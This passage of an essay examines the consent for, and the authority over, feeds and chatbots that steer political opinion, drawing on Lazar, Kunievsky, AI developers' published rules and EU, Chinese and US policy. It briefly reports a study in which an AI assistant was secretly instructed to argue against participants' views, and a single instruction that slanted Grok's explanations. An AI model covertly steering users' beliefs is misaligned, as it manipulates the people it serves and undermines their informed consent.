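Most people in the feed experiments were in a different position from Ann. Those in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* had chosen to install a browser extension and could end the experiment by removing it. About 45% of those who installed it kept it for less than a week. They may have had many reasons, but the figure suggests how many people leave when leaving is easy and they remember joining. A company that changed the feed by default would also affect people who would never have volunteered, and the experiments don't show how those people would react or whether they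 would agree.

People can also agree to take part in a study without agreeing to every influence in it. Participants in Velez and colleagues' study had agreed to use an AI assistant, but did not know it had been instructed to argue against their views. Researchers who conceal something like this usually have to get an ethics committee's approval and explain the concealment to participants afterwards. A commercial feed has no natural end at which the company would explain what it had done.

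For one week in 2012, Facebook researchers ran an experiment in which they showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, without telling them. Sunstein reports that the test included 689,003 people, and that their own posts shifted in the same emotional direction as their feeds. Yeung writes that after a public outcry, Facebook defended the test as an attempt to make its content more relevant and engaging, but its chief technology officer later acknowledged that the company had mishandled it.

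The objection to Facebook's test is that it altered people's emotions without asking them. That objection applies at least as strongly to permanently changing everyone's feed, so a company wouldn't avoid it by skipping the experiment. A permanent change would also affect far more people for much longer, and without an experiment nobody would learn what it did to them.

### What would answer the complaint

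Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, thinks there is less likely to be a convincing objection to a nudge if its goal is legitimate and it is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. He still sees room for objections to well-meant manipulation, especially when people have not consented to it. For a feed or chatbot that aims to change political attitudes, a company could meet Ann's complaints in the following ways:

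- It tells her the target and the method where she will see them, such as above the feed or at the start of a conversation, and lets her look at what it has demoted.
- It asks for her permission separately from its other terms, with neither answer selected in advance, and asks again from time to time.
- It gives her an equally good service if she refuses.
- It does not use her personal fears or moments of distress to choose what to show her.
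- It lets outsiders check that its claims are accurate and that its selection of posts does not mislead her.

These conditions don't rule out all hidden influence. Ann might want a calmer feed without wanting a notice for every insult it leaves out, just as a patient can agree to a trial knowing that she may receive a placebo. By agreeing in advance, Ann makes the company's goal one of her own. The company should ask her again later, because the feed may have changed the attitudes behind her first answer. To reduce the feed's influence on her new answer, the company could occasionally return her to an ordinary feed for a few weeks before asking.

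The main drawback is that the people the company most wants to influence may refuse the new feed. Suppose a tenth of users are very hostile, with an average thermometer gap of 90 degrees, and the rest have an average gap of 35, which makes the overall average 40.5. The new feed would reduce the gap by 6 degrees among the very hostile users and by 1 degree among the others.

| Who uses the new feed | Fall among the very hostile | Fall among the others | Fall across all users |
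|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Everyone except the very hostile | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

If all the very hostile users refuse, the company keeps 60% of the average effect but none of the effect on the group most likely to support violence. It might still report an improvement of 6.5 degrees, because the average gap would be 34 degrees among people using the new feed, compared with 40.5 among all users before the change. But 5.5 of those degrees would come from leaving out the people who refused.

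Hostile users who refused the new feed would still have no right to an audience. The company could demote their insults in the feeds of people who had agreed to the new feed, which would protect those readers without trying to change what the hostile users think. It could also invite the hostile users to talk to an open chatbot, and some might accept. To steer the rest despite their refusal, the company would need some authority other than their consent, such as a collective decision.

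## Who has the authority to set the target?

A company that steers people's opinions after they have refused needs the right to decide for them, even if its target is worthwhile and its method is honest. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) that good results cannot give anyone this right. Whoever holds power over how people relate to each other must also follow a fair procedure and have those people's authorization. Companies, governments, users and citizens' assemblies all have some claim to set a target for a population's opinions, but none fully meets this standard.

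### Why a good target is not enough

Lazar writes about software that carries and adapts communication between people, such as feeds, search engines and chatbots. He thinks the companies running this software govern their users, because to govern is to decide on, implement and enforce a community's basic norms. Language and custom also shape what everybody can say and do, but nobody can change them at will, whereas one executive can change a feed that can reach billions of people. Lazar's example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed so that politically polarizing posts would spread less.

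Suppose A runs a network that B, C and D use, and adjusts it so that they quarrel less and all three are happier. Lazar would still ask how A uses this power and who gave A the right to it. If no rule stops A from using the same tools to start quarrels next year, the others are free only as long as A stays well-meaning. If A alone decides how much quarrelling is too much, the others are not A's equals and have no say in the terms on which they live together. A cost-benefit analysis would leave out these objections because it covers only the effects of A's decisions.

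A fair procedure is not enough to give a body the authority to set the target. Facebook set up the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, to review its decisions about removing posts. Lazar finds many of the board's rulings reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but the board has its role only because the company chose to create it. In his view, the authority to govern has to come from the governed community through democratic procedures.

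People can question a company's authority even if it forces nobody to do anything. Lazar illustrates this with Pre-Emptopolis, an imaginary virtual city whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. Residents can't hit a neighbour or send a prohibited message, so the city needs no laws, threats or obedience. They could still ask what gave the designers the right to decide which acts to rule out, and users can likewise ask what gives a company the right to decide which posts a feed never shows them.

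Lazar has also proposed an aim for such power, which he calls communicative justice. He thinks a platform can use principles of free expression to decide what not to suppress, but not how to distribute attention, which is scarce. A just platform would help people form accurate beliefs, act together and be heard, and would distribute these benefits fairly. It would also promote enough tolerance and trust for people to listen to each other and accept decisions they cannot predict. Bridging pursues similar targets for relations between people. But he writes that even if an AI ruler met these aims perfectly, we would still have to ask who had authorized it.

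This standard may be too strict for a small website that readers can easily replace. Such a site is like a newspaper, which also influences opinion, and nobody thinks an editor needs a public mandate. The comparison is weaker for a network that decides which posts people see from their neighbours, and that they cannot leave without losing contact with those neighbours. Lazar accepts that an emergency can occasionally justify unaccountable power, and that where regulation is missing, a company can have temporary authority because it is competent and nobody else is available. Such a company should be working towards democratic rules that would replace its own discretion.

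### When steering shapes consent

Policies meant to change opinions are especially difficult to authorize democratically, because they can produce the consent that is supposed to authorize them. Suppose a government wants platforms to adjust their feeds to pursue some target, and 46% of voters approve. It introduces the new feed anyway and promises a referendum after a year. If the feed wins over one opponent in ten, approval rises by 5.4 points to 51.4%. Every ballot is genuine, but the government wins a vote that it would have lost before the feed was introduced.

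A government can influence voters' opinions without invalidating their consent. Governments teach history in schools and advertise their policies, and voters can still judge them. Opponents can answer an advertisement, but if the government controls how a feed is ranked, it also controls how many people see their answer.

Steering can't influence a vote held before it starts, but it could influence later votes to renew the mandate. To check for this, a government could let the mandate expire after a fixed period and keep a random group of users on an ordinary feed. If 52% of people with the steered feed approved of the target but only 46% of the comparison group did, the majority would depend on the steering. The test is imperfect because the two groups talk to each other, so the steering can also affect people on the ordinary feed.

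A law could also forbid targets that concern the government itself. Reducing affective polarization comes close to breaking such a rule. Even if supporters of each party become 2 degrees warmer towards the other, the change could favour the party in office, because anger may bring its opponents out to vote.

Majorities pose a similar danger to minorities. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han stress that losing groups keep accepting democratic results because they have a reasonable chance of winning later. A majority that used feeds to shrink the minority's support would take away that chance, and with it the minority's reason to accept the result.

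### Companies

American law gives companies wide freedom to choose how they rank posts. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove, demote or label users' posts. Trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

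The majority also reasoned that the constitutional right to free speech covers platforms' main feeds, because a platform that selects and ranks posts by its own standards is expressing itself, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. Texas wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints that platforms presented, but the Supreme Court held that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". By this reasoning, a state that ordered platforms to demote divisive opinions would probably lose in court, and a platform that chose to demote them would have a strong defence if a state tried to stop it.

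It is unclear how far this protection extends. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* describes the principles as dicta, meaning remarks that go beyond what the court needed to decide the case. McBrien's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (2024) reads the ruling as protecting mainly curation that enforces a platform's content rules. On that reading, a feed that demotes contempt under a published rule has a better claim to protection than one that only predicts clicks. A feed trained to raise thermometer ratings is harder to classify, because the company has chosen the result it wants but may have no view on any of the posts its software promotes.

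The ruling protects companies from the state but gives them no authority over users. Lazar argues that a company cannot treat the rules it uses to govern other people as mere self-expression.

AI developers publish their own rules about influencing opinion. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic tells its chatbot to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. It also wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its views "could have an outsized effect on society". Anthropic asks it to favour approaches that help people reason well and to avoid a "homogenization of views".

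The company thus rejects targets for what people believe, but it does not want everyone to think alike. That aim mainly limits how Claude behaves. In these passages, the company does not ask Claude to measure how varied public opinion is or to make it more varied.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, prohibited a model from ever steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints. A model could write persuasive political material for a general audience at a user's request, but not material designed to manipulate particular individuals or demographic groups.

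These rules would forbid a covert chatbot like the one in Velez and colleagues' experiment. They do less to prevent unintended bias, because a model can shift the opinion in a post even when its instructions are to preserve the writer's meaning. Outsiders also have little power over the rules. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Anthropic does not specify who is in charge of changing the document or who must approve changes.

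The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* excerpts an article by Shany, a legal scholar, and his co-authors. They find it unclear what sources Anthropic's guidelines draw on, and ask how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers critically examining the company. They still consider the constitution's publication a step in the right direction.

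Lazar adds that developers usually describe alignment as a way to control a model, but that its real target is the user, whose options it limits. The model exercises power too, because developers train it on broad principles that overlap and conflict, and leave most of the interpretation to it. Nobody at the company decides how to balance two principles in a particular conversation about immigration, so a user who objects to the balance has no decision-maker to appeal to.

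### Governments

An elected government has a better claim to authority than a company, since voters can remove it. Governments have taken widely different approaches to recommenders and chatbots.

The European Union tells companies which harms to consider but lets them choose the target. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic risks", including negative effects on civic discourse and elections (Article 34), and reduce the risks they find (Article 35). The Act does not define healthy civic discourse, so one company could adopt a target for reducing hostility to protect discourse, and another could decide that no target was necessary. Independent auditors, approved researchers and the European Commission can examine what each company has done.

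Lazar thinks this comes close to the right division of labour, in which democratic governments set a broad mandate and stay out of day-to-day decisions about speech. But the law leaves much unsettled. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that biased AI editing of users' posts is probably lawful. A slanted edit need not be false or illegal, and it is unclear whether judges would treat it as a systemic risk without evidence that it changes civic debate or voting.

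Enforcement is also uncertain. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the Digital Services Act's transparency rules. But Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform had withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to support an independent body giving researchers access to data. Without that data, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's target has helped or harmed civic discourse.

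The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that secretly frightened people out of voting could meet these conditions. One that secretly made people 2 degrees warmer towards their opponents might not, because a court would have to find both distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. Demoting insults would almost certainly be legal.

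The Act separately classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence elections or how people vote. According to Tsirtsis and colleagues, this leaves out the editing and explanation features they studied, because influencing votes is not the stated purpose of those features. If a company wrote "less hostility towards the other party" into its design documents, its system would be closer to counting as high-risk, so the rule could give companies a reason not to state their political aims.

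In China, the government sets the target. Rules in force since March 2022 require recommendation services to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". Services must display such content in prominent places, such as front pages and lists of popular searches, and those able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities. The same rules let users switch off personalized recommendations, but users cannot opt out of the state's target or vote out the government that set it.

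In July 2025, President Trump used the US government's power as a customer by ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order did not cover models sold to the public, but it could still affect them because a developer may prefer to train one model for all its customers.

Neutrality also needs a definition, and whoever defines it chooses a target. A neutral answer about climate policy could give both parties' positions equal space, reflect the average voter's view or follow the experts. Each would pull users in a different direction. The order presented programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should avoid. Another administration could keep the requirement of neutrality but give different examples of what violates it.

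Elections also give voters little control over such decisions. A voter who dislikes the government's target for feeds may support its policies on tax and health, and has only one vote. Courts can enforce limits between elections, but only if somebody can find out what the ranking does. Requiring companies to disclose their targets is therefore easier to defend than dictating those targets. Disclosure rules may also be easier to defend in American law, since Protect Democracy reports that the Supreme Court applied a test to them that is separate from its principles on editorial choice.

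### Users

Users could instead choose among ranking algorithms made by different organizations. Bluesky already works this way, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. Choosing a feed is real consent if people know what each feed is for. It also spreads power, because nobody can set a single target for a population that uses thousands of feeds.

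Lazar is sceptical of this solution. He thinks more individual choice could worsen the harms users do to each other, and that one user's consent cannot justify those harms to anyone else.

Language models could make user choice more meaningful. Lazar imagines an assistant that asks people in ordinary language what they want to see, searches their feeds for it and asks why when they reject something. This would improve on ranking by clicks. Users could include wishes about society in their instructions, but they still couldn't change what anybody else sees.

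If most people stick with the default feed, the company still sets the target for them, and it can respond to their complaints by pointing to the alternatives it offers.

### Citizens' assemblies and other public input

In 2021, Aviv Ovadya, who later co-wrote *Bridging Systems*, proposed that platforms hand some of their hardest policy decisions to "platform assemblies". A company would pay a randomly selected, representative group of people to study a question, hear from experts and affected groups, deliberate and make recommendations. Ovadya wanted an alternative to decisions by chief executives and to pressure from political parties. Assembly members can learn far more about a question than a typical voter, and they don't have to win elections.

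Companies have tried several kinds of public input. Facebook used to let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if at least 30% of users took part. In 2022 and 2023, Meta held deliberative forums with Stanford University, first on bullying in virtual spaces and then on chatbots. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot.

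| Process | Participants | Outcome | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook vote, 2012 | About 668,000 users | 88% opposed the proposed changes | No, because turnout was under 0.1% |
| Meta forum on virtual spaces, 2022 | More than 6,000 people in 32 countries | Views on how to deal with bullying and harassment | No |
| Meta forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Majorities accepted human-like chatbots if users are informed | No |
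| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | A list of principles for a chatbot | No, though Anthropic trained a test model on it |

The Facebook vote came closest to giving users power. The result would have been binding only if about 300 million of the company's more than one billion users had voted. Voters rejected changes that included abolishing the voting system, but Facebook abolished it anyway. The episode supports Lazar's worry that many people do not want to take part in governing a platform, and that a company can then stage participation while keeping control of the agenda.

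Anthropic's experiment went furthest in turning public input into a working system. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, the platform that highlights agreement between groups. The researchers turned statements with broad support into principles and trained a model on them. About half of these principles overlapped with Anthropic's, but as a set they emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. The model did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and showed less social bias.

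Anthropic and its partner still chose the participants, the voting method and how to turn statements into training instructions. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its commercial models, though it had no obligation to adopt any.

Governments can ignore citizens' assemblies. In 2019, France asked 150 randomly selected citizens to propose ways to cut carbon emissions. President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", then rejected three of the 149, and his government weakened or dropped many others. A law could make an assembly's decisions binding, but the assembly would then get its authority from the legislature that passed the law.

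Farrell and Han raise a deeper objection, that research on AI and democracy relies on an idealized picture of disinterested individuals who reason their way to agreement. In practice, people form their political views in groups such as unions, churches, parties and movements, and they accept compromises because they expect to deal with each other again. An assembly brings strangers together for a few weekends and then dissolves. Its members have no lasting organization behind them and no following they must persuade to accept the result.

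One example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States, which David Robinson studied in *Voices in the Code* (2022). Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate, then had to share it with patients and donors' families. These groups disagreed about what was fair and took a decade to reach a compromise. Not everyone was fully satisfied, but most could accept the result, and by then they had developed some common purpose.

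Farrell and Han also describe ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes Islamic centres, churches, childcare providers and rural organizers. In 2022, the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, which outraged some of ISAIAH's members and pleased others. The coalition stayed together because its leaders had spent years meeting to negotiate their differences, and the following year it helped pass a large package of social legislation.

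The criticism matters for a target that would shape opinion for years. A permanent council of organized groups could watch how a company carried out its mandate, notice when a target began to harm their members, and mobilize those members in protest, which an assembly could not do after it disbanded. But organized groups leave out people who belong to none, and Farrell and Han acknowledge that such groups can also nurture authoritarianism. A randomly selected assembly can include people outside these groups, so it could approve a target and lasting groups could monitor it.

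### Would the tools stay with those who want cohesion?

Whoever receives the authority to reduce division may later find division useful. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models what a ruling elite would do with public opinion if AI made persuasion cheap. In each period the elite wants one of two policies, and it needs the support of at least half the public to enact it. Which policy it wants depends on circumstances that change at random. It gains H whenever it gets its way. Moving public support from p to p′ has a cost that rises faster than the distance, for example

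k(p′ − p)²

where k is the price of persuasion.

Suppose that H is 1 and 80% of the public supports the policy that the elite wants now. In the next and final period, the elite is equally likely to want either policy. If k is 25, moving support from 80% to 50% would cost 25 × 0.3² = 2.25, which is more than the elite could gain. If k is 5, it would cost only 0.45. The table shows the elite's expected total gain over both periods, minus persuasion costs, for three levels of support it could choose now.

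| Support chosen now | Expected gain, expensive persuasion (k = 25) | Expected gain, cheap persuasion (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 1.50 | 1.775 |
| 70% | 1.25 | 1.85 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 1.55 |

Kunievsky proves that a single elite that moves opinion always moves it towards an even split, and moves it at least as far when persuasion is cheaper. The elite leaves a large majority alone unless persuasion is cheap enough. It then pays to shrink even a majority that agrees with it, because a 70% majority will be easier to reverse than a larger one if the elite changes its mind. A benevolent government would have the same incentive if it expected to change its mind as the evidence changed.

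Competition can reverse the result. In a second version, two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. An evenly split public is now a risk to the elite in power, because the rival can easily win it over. The ruling elite may prefer a majority so large that reversing it would cost the rival more than H. In the example, the majority has to exceed one half by more than the square root of H/k. That threshold is 70% support when k is 25 and about 95% when k is 5. When k is below 4, even unanimous support does not protect the ruling elite.

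Kunievsky also simulated a long contest between two such elites. They often kept society cohesive when persuasion was expensive, but when it was cheap, neither could protect a majority and opinion moved towards an even split.

The model assumes that an elite can move opinion exactly as far as it pays for, and that opinion stays there until someone moves it again. Real persuasion fades, and people may resent it or argue back. The model also allows only the elite in power to persuade, and covers a single yes-or-no question. It defines "polarization" as closeness to an even split. An evenly split country can still disagree amicably, and a majority of 95% can persecute the rest, so the model doesn't show that rulers would want people to hate each other. It does suggest that a ruler's interest in cohesion depends on how much persuasion costs and how strong rivals are, both of which can change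 after the tools exist.

A system that can predict which posts will calm a population can usually predict which will inflame it, so a successor would only have to reverse the ranking. Piccardi and colleagues used the same kind of hostility score to hide hostile posts from some people and add them to other people's feeds. Control can change suddenly, as when Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. A small change to a system can also be enough to bias it, as when one sentence in Grok's instructions tilted its explanations of posts about abortion.

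A company that wanted to limit this danger could avoid building the parts that are easiest to abuse, such as profiles of what persuades each user. It could also publish its ranking code and the data needed to check it, as X does for Community Notes. A new owner could stop publishing these, but that would alert people to look for changes in the ranking.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Consent | Accountability | Expertise | Reversibility | Resistance to capture |
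|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Weak, through terms of service | Mainly to owners, and to regulators where laws apply | High | Fast, but only if the company agrees | Low, since a new owner inherits the tools |
| Elected government | Indirect, through elections | To voters and courts | Moderate | Slow, and harder if steering protects the government | Low if it controls the ranking |
| Individual users | Strong for their own feeds, none for effects on others | Little for effects on others | Low | Immediate | High, unless most people keep the default |
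| Citizens' assembly | Indirect, through a representative sample | Weak once members go home | Moderate, with advice | Depends on whether an assembly meets again | Good against lobbying, poor against whoever sets the agenda |

The candidates have different weaknesses, which is a reason to divide the authority among them. A legislature could list opinions that no target may try to change, such as support for the governing party. An assembly could decide whether a proposed target was worth pursuing, and the company could work out how to meet it. Users could refuse the new feed, and outside researchers could measure its effects. Anyone who wanted to turn a target into propaganda would then have to win over several bodies instead of one. But a good target could stall at any of these stages, and the existing ranking would stay in place even though it had passed none of them.

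Lazar considers two kinds of organization that might carry out a democratic mandate: a public platform independent of the government that funds it, like the BBC, and a private platform barred from relying on engagement and surveillance for profit. He thinks private companies are better at making platforms entertaining and innovative, and that changing their incentives is the more promising path. He regards states as both the greatest threat to free communication and its main guarantors, so either kind of organization would need protection from the government that gave it the mandate.

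A large platform has users in well over a hundred countries, and most of them can't vote in the country whose legislature or assembly approves the target. EU rules already change how platforms treat people elsewhere, because a single worldwide policy is cheaper to run. Setting a separate target in each country would respect self-government where it exists, but it would also give authoritarian governments a ready-made system for steering opinion. They could cite the democracies' example when they demanded to use it.
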